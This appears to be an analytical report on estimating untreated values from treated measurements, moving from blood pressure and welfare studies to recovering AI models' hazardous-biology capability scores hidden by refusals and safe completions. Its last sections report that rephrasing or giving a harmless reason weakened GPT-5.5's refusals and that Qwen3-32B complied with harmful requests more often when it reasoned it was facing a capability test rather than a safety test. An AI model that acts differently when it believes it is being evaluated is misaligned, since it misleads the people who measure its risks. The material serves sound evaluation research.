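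The Mexican cash transfer programme PROGRESA paid poor rural families whose children attended school, and the government chose at random which villages got it first. *Heterogeneous impacts in PROGRESA* (Djebbari and Smith, 2008) explains that the other villages kept some older, less generous welfare programmes, which PROGRESA families had to leave. Subtracting the measured effect from a PROGRESA family's consumption would therefore estimate what the family would consume under the older programmes, rather than with no help at all.

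Treatment status can also be wrong. In Yap and colleagues' study, 1,667 people reported in a questionnaire that they took blood pressure drugs, but the researchers couldn't confirm this from the nurse's interview records and counted them as untreated. That is under 2% of the number counted as treated, so it can't have mattered much. But if a study misses half of its treated people, and they resemble the half it finds, the correction removes only half of the bias.

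The opposite mistake is to correct people who have a prescription but don't take the pills. The drug has no effect on them, so adding 10 makes their readings 10 too high. This is probably common, since *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* (Sundström, Lind and colleagues, 2018) describes adherence to blood pressure drugs as low.

Dose matters for the same reason. *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Smith, 2022) gives the example of a marriage counselling course with eight sessions, where some couples attend all eight and others one or two. Recording all of them as "treated" combines different treatments, so differences in how much counselling couples had may look like differences in how they respond to it.

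### Unit-treatment additivity

Statisticians call the assumption of a constant effect *unit-treatment additivity*. Cox and Reid write the response of unit $s$ to treatment $j$ as

$$\xi_s + \tau_j,$$

where $\xi_s$ is a number belonging to the unit and $\tau_j$ is a number belonging to the treatment. The response also mustn't depend on which treatments other units get. Switching a unit from control to treatment replaces one $\tau$ with another and leaves $\xi_s$ alone, so the change is the same for every unit. The additive correction relies on exactly this.

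The assumption comes from agricultural experiments, where treatments such as fertilisers were applied to plots of land. Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, attributes it to Ronald Fisher, although Fisher never wrote it as an equation. Jerzy Neyman had defined the effect of a treatment on an individual plot in 1923 and knew that it could vary between plots, but he cared about averages. *Problem of causal inference* quotes him as saying in 1935 that if two treatments had the same average yield, whether they affected single plots differently was "uninteresting and academic".

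In the 1935 paper, Neyman and two colleagues claimed to prove that the Latin square, a popular layout in which each treatment appears once in every row and every column of the field, gives biased results. This started a long dispute. Martin Wilk and Oscar Kempthorne developed the argument in 1957, and that summer Kempthorne chaired a six-week meeting on the subject in Colorado. David Cox, who attended, argued in 1958 that the critics had asked the wrong question and that Fisher had been right. Kempthorne himself later used the additive model.

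Neyman's view is enough for a geneticist, who only needs an average. Bailey defends additivity for a different use, which is applying results to new units. The plots, animals and students in the experiments Bailey worked on were chosen for convenience, not sampled at random from a population, and the experimenters wanted to apply the results elsewhere, for example to farmers' fields. Bailey calls such extrapolation "impossible" without additivity. That is a little too strong, since an average effect also applies to new units if they resemble the old ones in everything that influences their response. But nobody can be sure of that resemblance when the original units were chosen for convenience. Even if the new units do resemble the old ones, only the average applies to them, and correcting the value for a single new unit requires a constant effect.

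Cox and Reid also give a looser version, in which each response includes a random term with a mean of zero. The effect can then vary randomly from unit to unit, but not with the unit's other characteristics. They show that the usual analysis of an experiment works equally well under this version, which corresponds to the case where the errors $d - m$ cancel in a large group but remain in each individual value.

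### Choosing the scale

An effect that is constant on one scale usually isn't constant on another. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, give the example of job training that raises everyone's earnings by the same amount. The training raises the logarithm of earnings more for people with low incomes, because the gain is a larger proportion of what they earn.

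For cholesterol, a constant correction works on the logarithmic scale if the drug removes the same fraction of everyone's LDL. A statin that removes 40% lowers the natural logarithm of LDL by 0.51 in every patient. Adding 0.51 to the logarithm of a treated reading and converting back is the same as dividing the reading by 0.6, which recovers the untreated value exactly.

A theorem comes close to guaranteeing that a suitable scale exists. If, at every level, a larger share of one group than of the other falls below it, the scale can be stretched and compressed so that the two groups' distributions differ only by a constant shift. Cox published the result in 1984 and credited it to G. E. H. Reuter, whose proof is lost, so Ding and colleagues supplied a new one. But the new scale may be meaningless. They note that a cube root makes sense for a volume but not for a sum of money. The theorem also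 concerns the distributions of two groups, so the effect on individual units can vary even on the new scale.

The problem is worst when the scale is arbitrary, and Ding and colleagues give test scores as an example. Going from 20 to 30 on a test may not take the same improvement in ability as going from 80 to 90.

### What a randomised trial can test

Nobody can check additivity for a single unit, because that would require both its treated and untreated responses. However, a randomised trial can be used to test some of the consequences of additivity. Cox and Reid suggest dividing the units into groups by a characteristic recorded beforehand and estimating the effect in each group. If the effect is constant, the estimates should differ only by chance.

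Another test needs no extra information about the units. Since $Y_t = Y_c - m$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_t) = \mathrm{Var}(Y_c) + \mathrm{Var}(m) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_c, m).$$

If $m$ is constant, the last two terms are zero and the treated and untreated groups have the same variance, so a clear difference in variance rules out a constant effect. The statin that cuts LDL by 40%, for example, would also cut its standard deviation by 40%, leaving the treated group with 36% of the untreated group's variance. *A randomization-based perspective of analysis of variance* (2016) uses the equal-variance property for experiments with any number of treatments.

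Equal variances don't prove that the effect is constant. Suppose that four people have untreated blood pressures of 130, 140, 150 and 160, and that a drug lowers them by 0, 20, 0 and 20. Their treated pressures are 130, 120, 150 and 140. These are the untreated values minus 10, in a different order, so the distribution shifts down by 10 and its variance and shape stay the same. A trial of this drug would look exactly like a trial of one that lowers everyone's pressure by 10, yet adding 10 would give the wrong untreated value for all four people. Ding and colleagues say it is hard to imagine a real treatment whose effects vary substantially but still shift the distribution this uniformly. That is a reasonable judgement about treatments, but the data can't confirm it.

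In practice, the analyst also doesn't know the size of the supposedly constant effect, so Ding and colleagues try many values. For each value, they fill in every unit's missing response as if that value were right. They then repeatedly reassign the units to treatment and control at random, and count how often the two groups' distributions of responses differ in shape as much as they did in the real trial. They reject a constant effect only if no plausible value fits. They applied the method to Head Start, an American preschool programme, and found that its effects varied substantially between children, even after allowing for age, initial skills and whether the child was learning two languages. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) extends the method with machine learning to account for the units' recorded characteristics.

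### How far effects could vary

If $d$ is the correct average, the correction's typical error for one unit is the standard deviation of $m$. Rejecting a constant effect doesn't establish how large this error could be. A trial can't measure it directly, because it gives the distribution of responses in each group but doesn't match each treated response to its untreated counterpart.

Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997), in *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, worked out what can be learned anyway, building on much older results in probability. The variance of the effects is

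$$\mathrm{Var}(m) = \sigma_t^2 + \sigma_c^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_t\sigma_c,$$

where $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations in the treated and untreated groups and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two responses of the same unit. The trial gives both standard deviations but not $\rho$. The variance is smallest if treatment leaves everyone in the same order, so that the person with the highest untreated value also has the highest treated value. It is largest if treatment reverses the order.

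Djebbari and Smith calculated both extremes for PROGRESA's effect on consumption per person. Consumption without the programme averaged 202 pesos in 1998 and 176 in 1999.

| | November 1998 | November 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect (pesos) | 4.83 | 15.79 |
| Standard deviation of effects if the order is kept | 12.21 | 3.01 |
| Standard deviation of effects if the order is reversed | 260.90 | 224.02 |
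| Households that gained if the order is kept | 84% | 100% |
| Households that gained if the order is reversed | 51% | 54% |

The ranges are so wide that the 1999 data fit both a programme that helped every household and one that helped barely half. Djebbari and Smith consider a complete reversal unrealistic, because the families who do best with the programme would have to be the ones who do worst without it. The truth is probably much nearer the lower end of each range, but the trial doesn't show how near.

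The lower figure is still useful because it is the least variation consistent with the data. It was large enough to reject a constant effect at the 10% level in 1998, but not in 1999. Djebbari and Smith think incomplete implementation explains part of the difference between the two years. About a third of the 1998 sample was not yet eligible for the programme, so some of the apparent variation in effect probably came from differences in who had been treated. Heckman and colleagues ran the same test on women in an American job training experiment, and Smith reports that they easily rejected a constant effect.

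Suppose that blood pressure in a trial has a standard deviation of 15 mmHg in both groups, so the variance test finds no evidence against a constant effect. If $\rho$ is 1, the drug has the same effect on everyone. But if $\rho$ is 0.8, which is still a strong correlation, the effects have a standard deviation of about 9.5 mmHg, nearly as large as the usual correction of 10 mmHg. *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (Clements, Heckman and Smith, 1994), an earlier version of the study, concluded that experiments in general determine only the average effect, unless everyone responds alike, which has to be assumed.

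### How much people differ in their response to drugs

Comparing each patient's blood pressure before and after treatment does not measure how much the drug's effect varies, because pressure also changes for many other reasons. *Impact of Renin–Angiotensin–Aldosterone System (RAAS) Gene Polymorphism in Essential Hypertension* describes a study of severe hypertension in which changes in systolic pressure ranged from a rise of 28 mmHg to a fall of 76 mmHg among patients on a placebo. Among patients on active drugs, they ranged from a rise of 12 mmHg to a fall of 76 mmHg. Since the changes varied this widely without a drug, a wide spread among treated patients is not evidence that the drug's effect varies.

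*Individual response to treatment* makes the same point about an asthma trial. If two measurements of one patient are independent, their difference has twice the variance of a single measurement. If a person's blood pressure readings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 14 mmHg. A drug that lowered everyone's blood pressure by exactly 10 mmHg would still seem to raise it in about 24% of patients.

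A trial has to give the same person the same drugs more than once to separate real differences from chance. Sundström and colleagues say such trials are surprisingly rare. They designed one for people in Sweden with mildly raised blood pressure, using four common drugs: lisinopril, candesartan, hydrochlorothiazide and amlodipine. Each participant was to take all four in random order, for seven to nine weeks each with a week of placebo in between, then repeat two of them.

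*Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* (2023) covers 1,468 treatment periods in 270 people. The best drug differed from person to person by more than chance could explain. Choosing the best drug for each person would lower systolic pressure by an average of 4.4 mmHg more than giving everyone the same drug. Compared with giving everyone lisinopril, which worked best overall, the gain would be 3.1 mmHg, according to PACE-CME's summary for doctors, *Substantial variation in SBP response to common antihypertensive drugs* (2023).

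The trial compared the drugs with one another, so it measured differences between their effects. If every drug had a constant effect, the difference between any two would be the same for everyone. It wasn't, so at least some of the effects must vary. The trial ruled out large individual differences between lisinopril and candesartan, but the effect of each could still vary from patient to patient. Both drugs act on the same hormone system, so a patient who responds weakly to one may well respond weakly to the other.

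The drugs' effect could vary partly with the patient's starting pressure, if they remove a percentage of it rather than a fixed amount. This would distort an estimated association only slightly. In the example with eight people, a drug that cut pressure by 10% would lower the three treated pressures by 15, 15 and 16. Adding the average of those back to each treated pressure would give an estimated effect of 9.8 for the variant, when the true effect is 10.

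### Drug combinations

Someone who takes two blood pressure drugs doesn't get the full effect of both. Wu, Kraja and colleagues (2005) reviewed 137 clinical trials of single drugs and 28 of combinations in *A summary of the effects of antihypertensive medications on measured blood pressure*. They found that adding a second drug lowered systolic pressure 84% as much as that drug does alone, and diastolic pressure only 65% as much.

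In their figures, an ACE inhibitor alone lowers blood pressure by 12.5/9.5 mmHg (systolic/diastolic) and a thiazide alone by 15.3/9.8, which add up to 27.8/19.3. If the thiazide is the second drug and its effect shrinks as the review suggests, the pair lowers pressure by only 25.4/15.9. Simple addition then overestimates the systolic effect by 2.4 mmHg and the diastolic effect by 3.4, about a fifth of the true diastolic effect.

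This kind of error can bias an association as well as individual values. People with higher untreated blood pressure tend to take more drugs, and so do carriers of variants that raise blood pressure. If the correction is too large only for people on several drugs, it will be too large for carriers more often than for non-carriers, and the variants' effect will be overestimated.

But the source of the constants matters more. Yap and colleagues also assumed that the effects of different drugs add up, but they used a different review and added 17.3 mmHg to the systolic pressure of someone on the same two drugs. That is 8 mmHg less than the figure based on Wu and colleagues, even after the allowance for overlap.

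### When a gene changes how well the drug works

Variation in drug response harms a genetic study most when the gene under study causes it. Suppose a variant has no effect on untreated blood pressure but makes a drug less effective, so that the drug lowers pressure by 8 mmHg in carriers and 12 in non-carriers. In each group, 23% of people take the drug. The analyst adds 10 mmHg, the correct average effect, to each treated person's reading. The corrected values are then 2 too high for treated carriers and 2 too low for treated non-carriers, so the variant seems to raise pressure by $0.23 \times 4 = 0.92$ mmHg, which is as large as the effects geneticists usually look for.

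When carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to take the drug, $d$ cancels out of the bias formula, so every constant gives the same wrong answer.

Masca, Sheehan and Tobin (2010), in *Pharmacogenetic interactions and their potential effects on genetic analyses of blood pressure*, studied the problem by simulating three plausible scenarios. Adding a constant and censored normal regression both worked well when no gene changed the drug's effect, but gave biased estimates for particular variants when one did. Methods that discard the treated reading and substitute another value, or record only whether a person has high blood pressure, avoided this bias but consistently performed worse overall. Masca and colleagues still recommend the methods that use the treated reading, with caution wherever a gene might plausibly change the drug's effect.

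Comparing a variant's effect in treated and untreated people can be a misleading check, because doctors select whom to treat. If they treated exactly the 23% of people with the highest untreated blood pressure, and pressures followed a bell curve, the variant's effect among the treated would be about 42% of its effect among the untreated, even with a drug that lowered everyone's pressure by the same amount. Real prescribing follows blood pressure less strictly, so selection alone could explain the 57% that Yap and colleagues found.

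### Where the estimate comes from and where it is applied

The constant can't come from comparing treated and untreated people in the same survey, because the treated people had higher blood pressure to begin with. Random assignment solves this problem because the two groups start out the same on average.

Even a good trial measures a drug's effect only in its own participants. Wu and colleagues found that ACE inhibitors and beta-blockers lowered blood pressure less in African Americans than in other patients, while calcium channel blockers and thiazides lowered it more. Adding back the average effect across all patients would therefore overcorrect African Americans on an ACE inhibitor and undercorrect those on a thiazide.

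People who take a drug in ordinary life differ from trial participants in ways other than ethnicity. The correction requires the average effect among the people it will be applied to, which Smith distinguishes from the average over a whole population. Patients whose drug does little for them often switch to another, so those still taking a drug may respond better than trial participants did. But trial participants probably take their pills more reliably. These differences have opposite effects on the estimate, which may not cancel.

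Smith's example is a book that makes the case for marriage. Most of the studies it reviews estimate the effect of marriage on people who chose to marry, but its policy chapter reads as though everyone would benefit equally. If people have some idea of whether marriage would suit them, marriage could have had quite a different effect on those who stayed single.

### Floors

If a measurement has a floor, a constant correction can give the wrong value even when the underlying effect is constant. Suppose a drug lowers some substance in the blood by 40 units, and the laboratory test can't register anything below 20. Patients with untreated levels of 60, 45 and 30 would all get a reading of 20 after treatment. Adding 40 gives 60 for all three, which is right for the first patient, 15 too high for the second and 30 too high for the third. The drug's measured effect was 40 units for the first patient,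 25 for the second and 10 for the third.

A different constant or a percentage wouldn't help, because any formula that uses only the reading gives all three patients the same answer. Tests of harmful capability also have floors, at zero on open questions and at chance level on multiple-choice ones.

Smith describes a check for whether a treatment has the same effect on everyone. If 10% of an untreated group has no earnings and a programme raises everyone's earnings by the same amount, nobody in the treated group should have zero earnings, and 10% should have exactly that amount. The check also works for a treatment that lowers scores. If 10% of treated units score exactly at the floor and the treatment lowers every score by $d$, then 10% of untreated units should score exactly $d$ above the floor. If the untreated scores are spread out instead, the treatment lowered some by more than others.

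## Does safety training lower a score by a constant amount?

A model loses points by refusing a question only if it would otherwise have answered correctly. A model that knows little biology loses almost nothing by refusing biology questions, while one that knows a lot loses a point on nearly every refusal. So if safety training works through refusals, the loss should grow with the model's capability, much as a statin lowers LDL more in a patient who starts with more of it.

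### A model of refusals

Suppose that a model would score $C$ on a test if it answered every question. After safety training, it refuses a share $r$ of the questions (the refusal rate) and answers the others as well as before. Let $g$ be the average score on a refused question. If the model is as likely to refuse easy questions as hard ones, its treated score $S$ is

$$S = (1-r)\,C + r\,g,$$

and the mitigation effect is

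$$m = C - S = r\,(C-g).$$

On open questions, a refusal normally earns nothing, so $g$ is zero and the model loses a fixed percentage of its score. Suppose two models both refuse half the questions, and safety training lowers model A's score from 40% to 20% and model B's from 80% to 40%. An evaluator who added model A's 20-point loss back to model B's score would get 60%, which is 20 points too low.

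This error will usually make a model look safer than it is. Published figures for the effect of safety training come from older models, and evaluators mostly want to correct the scores of newer, more capable ones. If the refusal rate stays the same, a constant taken from a weaker model is too small for a stronger one.

The value of $g$ depends on how the test and the product handle refusals. Suppose the test has four options per question and the evaluator's software requires an answer, so a model that would otherwise refuse picks at random. Then $g$ is 25%, and models A and B lose 7.5 and 27.5 points. Some products give a weaker answer instead of refusing where their safeguards apply. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 scores about as well as its Claude Opus 4.8 model in areas where Fable's safety classifiers trigger, so $g$ in those areas is roughly Opus 4.8's score. If model B got 60%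 on the half of the questions its safeguards affect, it would lose only 10 points.

### Working back to the untreated score

Solving the first equation for $C$ gives

$$C = \frac{S - r\,g}{1-r}.$$

When $g$ is zero, this becomes $S/(1-r)$. Dividing Model B's treated score of 40% by 0.5 recovers its original 80%, in the same way that dividing a patient's LDL by 0.6 undoes a 40% cut. The result also equals the model's score on the questions it answered, so an evaluator who has the individual answers can leave out the refusals and average the rest.

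An evaluator who has only the overall score needs a separate estimate of the refusal rate, and the corrected score becomes very sensitive to that estimate when refusals are common. If model B's true refusal rate is 50% but the evaluator believes it is 45%, the corrected score is 73% when it should be 80%. If the model instead refuses 95% of questions and scores 4%, the corrected score should still be 80%, but an estimated refusal rate of 94% gives 67% and an estimate of 96% gives 100%.

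Even with an exact count of refusals, a high refusal rate leaves few answers for estimating accuracy. If a model answers all 200 questions on a test and gets 80% right, its score has a standard error of about 3 points. If it refuses 95% of them, only 10 answers remain, and the standard error at the same accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 10}$, or about 13 points. A score of 80% on those 10 answers is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from the mid-50s to nearly 100%.

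If the model refuses everything, $r$ is 1 and the treated score equals $g$ whatever the model's capability, so no formula can recover the capability from that score. GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal of SecureBio's task on evading DNA screening hid a record score. Claude Opus 5 also refused the tasks in a test of whether it could run a harmful influence campaign, but Anthropic found that its helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run one autonomously.

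### When refused questions are harder or easier

The inverse formula assumes that a model would do as well on the questions it refuses as on those it answers. This is doubtful, because safety training is supposed to make models refuse the most dangerous questions, and those may need different knowledge. In SecureBio's protein-design tasks, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well as any other model on every task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps. Its success in running the design tools is only indirect evidence of how well it can plan.

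Suppose a model refuses half of a test and gets 80% of the other half right. If it would have got 60% of the refused questions right, its untreated score is 70%, and if it would have got 95% of them right, the untreated score is 87.5%. The inverse formula gives 80% in both cases. Without any assumption about the refused questions, the evaluator knows only that the model would have got somewhere between none and all of them right. Writing $A$ for the score on the answered questions,

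$$(1-r)A \;\le\; C \;\le\; (1-r)A + r.$$

In this example, the untreated score could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The range is always as wide as the refusal rate. Asking more questions of the same kind makes $A$ more precise but doesn't narrow the range. If each question has four options, the evaluator can reasonably assume that the model would do no worse than chance on the refused half, which raises the bottom of the range to 52.5%.

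OpenAI uses both ends of this range. One of its biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which people mostly learn by doing the work or by knowing others who do it. Models refuse some of these questions or answer them only in part. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore gives each model's ordinary score and the score it would have if every refusal or partial answer counted as correct. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% on the first measure and 83.8% on the second. The threshold for concern is 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

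GPT-5.4 was well below the threshold on one measure and above it on the other. The refusal model gives a figure in between. If refused questions earned nothing, the 18.8-point difference is the refusal rate. GPT-5.4 then answered 81.2% of the questions and got 65% of the total right, so it scored 80.0% on those it answered. This is exactly the threshold, but the estimate relies on only about 49 answered questions, and its standard error of nearly 6 points is too large to show which side of the threshold the model is on. If the model got a quarter of the refused questions right by chance, the refusal rate would be 25% and the score on the rest would be 78%.

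The upper measure is a sensible precaution, because OpenAI would rather overestimate a dangerous capability than miss it, but it is a poor way to compare models, because a model's score rises when it refuses more questions. A model that is right on 80% of the questions it answers scores 82% if it refuses one question in ten and 86% if it refuses three in ten. The best of the three GPT-5.6 models on this measure was Terra, the cheaper mid-range version, with 84.1%. The flagship, Sol, scored lower. The gap could be due to chance on such a short test or to a difference in refusals, so it is weak evidence that Terra knows more biology.

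### Scores on answered questions only

SecureBio usually scores models only on the questions they answer, which it calls refusal-corrected scoring. In April 2026, it tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the filters for biological content switched off. On its test of molecular biology methods, GPT-5.5 refused no questions and scored 56.2%. Only Claude Opus 4, an older model, scored higher on the questions it answered, and it refused more than half of the test.

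Opus 4 may have been better at molecular biology, or the half of the questions it answered may have been easier. If a model refuses half of a test and gets 60% of the rest right, its score on the full test could lie anywhere between 30% and 80%, a range that extends well above and below 56.2%. SecureBio's test on especially dangerous human pathogens is a more extreme case. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%, and Opus 4 again did better on the questions it answered, but it refused over 90% of the questions, and SecureBio marks its result with a warning sign on the chart. A model that answers one question in ten and gets 70% of those right could score anywhere from 7% to 97% without safety measures.

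Even a modest refusal rate can change a ranking. On World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of questions and got 57.2% on the others, compared with 53.2% for GPT-5.5. If the refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-5.4 scores about 48%, below GPT-5.5. Without safety measures, it could score anywhere from 48% to 64%, so we can't tell from these figures which model has more of this knowledge.

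### A constant shift in log-odds

Safety training could also make a model's answers worse without making it refuse. It might become vaguer, or add so many cautions that it leaves out a step the rubric requires. A model of refusals doesn't describe this kind of loss well. An alternative comes from educational testing, where researchers often assume that the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. They measure both in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

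$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If safety training works like a fixed reduction in ability, it subtracts the same number from the log-odds of a correct answer whatever the model's original score, but the loss in percentage points varies. Subtracting 1 lowers a score of 50% (log-odds of 0) to 27%, a loss of 23 points, but lowers a score of 90% (log-odds of about 2.2) only to 77%, a loss of 13. A very able model has ability to spare on most questions, so a small reduction rarely changes its answer. Weak models also lose little, because they have few points to lose.

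The table compares this with a constant loss of 20 points and with a model that refuses half the questions and scores zero on them.

| Untreated score | Treated score, constant loss of 20 points | Treated score, half refused | Treated score, log-odds reduced by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 10% | 8% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 25% | 27% |
| 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 70% | 45% | 77% |

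All three give the same result for a model with an untreated score of 40%, so you can't tell from a single pair of scores which one is right. A second pair may not be enough either, because the log-odds model and the constant loss agree to within a point at 80%, though they differ by 7 points at 90%. An additive correction could therefore work quite well for models in the middle of the scale if safety training weakened their answers slightly, but it would fail for the same models if they refused half the questions.

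Reversing a log-odds shift means adding it back to the log-odds of the score measured after safety training. This fails at 0% and 100%, where the log-odds are infinite. It is also only approximate for the average score on a test whose questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, for an average of 50%. Reducing its log-odds by 1 on every question lowers the average by about 10 points. If the model had a 50% chance on every question, the same reduction would lower the average by about 23 points.

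### Published scores with and without safety training

The system card for OpenAI's deep research model is the best early source of paired scores. It compares the launched version with a pre-mitigation version on several biology tests. GPT-5.6 Sol has a pair of scores on ReproBAIT, SecureBio's test of whether an AI agent can rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. The score is the share of the original tool's performance that the agent recovers.

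| Model and test | Without safety training | With safety training | Mitigation effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, long biothreat questions | Above 20% in every category | 0% | More than 20 |
| Deep research, virology multiple choice | 62% | 55% | 7 |
| Deep research, WMDP biology | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Deep research, faulty lab protocols | Below 28% | 28% | Negative |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReproBAIT | 85% | 82% | 3 |

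The effect of the same safety training on deep research's scores ranged from eliminating the score on one test to raising it slightly on another. A constant measured on one of these tests would therefore be useless for correcting scores on the others.

The loss from safety training also varies between models. Every safety-trained model scored 0% on the long biothreat questions, so each model's loss equals its score without safety training. Deep research's score without safety training was considerably higher than earlier models', so it lost more. An evaluator who added an earlier model's loss to deep research's 0% would have gotten the earlier model's score without safety training, which underestimates deep research.

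The two multiple-choice tests also provide some evidence against the alternatives to a constant. If the virology score fell from 62% to 55% because the model got no credit for questions it refused, the refusal rate was about 11%. On WMDP biology, a set of 1,520 published questions on hazardous knowledge, the same refusal rate would have lowered the score from 90% to 80%. If safety training had instead reduced the model's log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on both tests (about 0.29), the WMDP score would have fallen to 87%. It didn't fall at all, and with so many questions even a 3-point drop should have been visible.

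The likely reason is that WMDP's exam-style factual questions rarely prompt a refusal, while troubleshooting a virology experiment looks more like practical help. This is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't give refusal rates for the two tests. The 7-point difference on the 350-question virology test is also uncertain. It is a little under two standard errors if the two scores are independent, though the real uncertainty is probably smaller because both versions answered the same questions.

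The negative effect on the lab protocols is impossible under the refusal model when refusals earn nothing, because refusing can't gain points. With 108 questions, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the negative effect could be chance. But the two versions differ in more than their refusals. OpenAI describes the pre-mitigation model as having "a different post-training procedure" from the launched one, and the launched version may have had better training for this kind of question. For the hacking tests without web access, OpenAI also tuned settings and tools to improve performance, but only for the pre-mitigation model. Any gap on those tests would combine the effects of safety training and better elicitation.

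Another 2026 comparison has the same weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model for approved life-science researchers. OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.5 further on biology and teaching it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it still refuses malicious requests for help making a biological weapon. On a test of predicting how changes to a lab procedure affect the result, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. The extra biology training could explain the entire gap, and so could refusals if GPT-5.5 had refused about 12% of the questions. On one virology test, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.5.

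Safety measures may also lower a score without causing refusals. In one of OpenAI's persuasion tests, the model plays a con artist who tries to get money out of another AI model. OpenAI didn't report a pre-mitigation score for this test, reasoning that deep research doesn't refuse the task, so the launched version already shows its full ability. But OpenAI also notes that safety measures may reduce a model's capacity for manipulation in this test. If so, counting refusals would miss the loss.

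### Partial answers

The refusal model treats every response as either a full attempt or a refusal, but since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to also give responses in between. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A model trained this way answers harmless requests directly. When a request is sensitive but not forbidden, it gives a *safe completion*, which is general guidance without the details that someone could act on. If even that would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

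The training has two stages. First, the model learns from example responses written with reference to the relevant safety policy. Then it practises on many prompts, and other AI models grade each response for safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is $h \times s$. Suppose a complete answer to a risky question gets 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A curt refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. If a general overview gets 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward is 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

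To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model was more helpful by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 4. A flat refusal gets 1 and a partial answer gets 3, so the improvement suggests that partial answers replaced some refusals. The approach was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at safely completing unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals.

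A partial answer can earn points, and a more capable model can put more correct material into it. The score on an incompletely answered question therefore rises with capability, and $g$ is no longer a fixed number that an evaluator can look up. Suppose that a model would score 80% without safety training. With it, the model refuses 20% of questions, gives partial answers to another 40% that earn half the points a full answer would, and answers the remaining 40% in full. Its treated score is

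$$0.4 \times 80\% + 0.4 \times 40\% = 48\%.$$

An evaluator who counts only outright refusals divides 48% by 0.8 and gets 60%. An evaluator who also counts partial answers as refusals divides 48% by 0.4 and gets 120%.

Dividing a model's score by the share of runs in which it didn't refuse can give an estimated capability above 100%, because a model can earn points even in runs where it refuses. This happens with GPT-5.5's scores on several of SecureBio's protein-design tasks. On one task, the model stated a refusal in every run but still earned points, because it went on to research an "alternative" workflow that met many of the criteria for the original one. In another case, it declined to recommend a design tool for a dangerous purpose but then listed several correct choices as generally relevant. On the DNA screening task, it wholly or partly refused in 23% of runs, but it typically submitted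 a partly correct answer in those runs.

SecureBio leaves out every run that contains a refusal statement, even if the model went on to earn points. In the example above, this would leave only the full answers and recover the correct 80%, provided that those questions were typical. But on tasks where the model nearly always refuses, few or no runs remain. Leaving out refusals also doesn't help when a model withholds details without saying so, because the answer looks like one from a model that doesn't know the details, and the grader marks it down.

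Safe completion therefore makes the loss harder to measure than refusal training does, even if it is better for users. It also tends to remove what a good rubric rewards. A rubric for a dangerous protocol gives points for specific quantities and for knowing how to fix a failed step, and under OpenAI's policy, procedural guidance and troubleshooting can make a response unsafe.

### How the wording of a test changes refusals

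Refusal rates depend on both the model and the test. GPT-5.5 refused no questions on SecureBio's virology test, 0.1% of the questions on human pathogens, 4.9% of World-Class Bio and 23% of runs on the screening task. It stated a refusal in every run of one protein-design task. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the human-pathogen questions, compared with GPT-5.5's 0.1%. GPT-5.5's biological filters were off during the tests, which may explain part of that difference.

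An evaluator can't use the refusal rate from one test to correct the score on another. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio. Correcting that score for the model's 66% refusal rate on SecureBio's high-risk prompts would give 200%.

Wording alone can determine whether a model answers or refuses. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, for the technical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered in full when the request was phrased like an engineering problem, but refused when it was phrased as "tell me how to". SecureBio's biologists also found that they could sometimes weaken GPT-5.5's refusals by giving a harmless reason for the request.

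A model's refusals may also depend on whether it treats a request as a test of its abilities or of its safety. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They chose 55 harmful requests that often led the model to remark that someone might be testing it, and ran each request 500 times. Another AI model sorted these remarks by the kind of test they described. Qwen complied in 57.3% of runs when its remarks described a test of its abilities, such as following complex instructions, compared with 25.2% when they described a test of its safety.

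This is an association in one model, on requests chosen because they provoked such remarks. Something else in the model's reasoning may have influenced both the remark and the decision to comply, so the figures don't show that a model becomes more willing to comply because it believes it is taking a capability test. The association is still a problem for correcting scores. If refused questions score zero, the correction multiplies the treated score by about 1.7 at a compliance rate of 57.3%, and by about 4 at a rate of 25.2%. An evaluator who measured refusals on prompts that looked like a safety test, then applied the result to a test that looked like a biology exam, could overestimate the model's capability by a factor of more than two.

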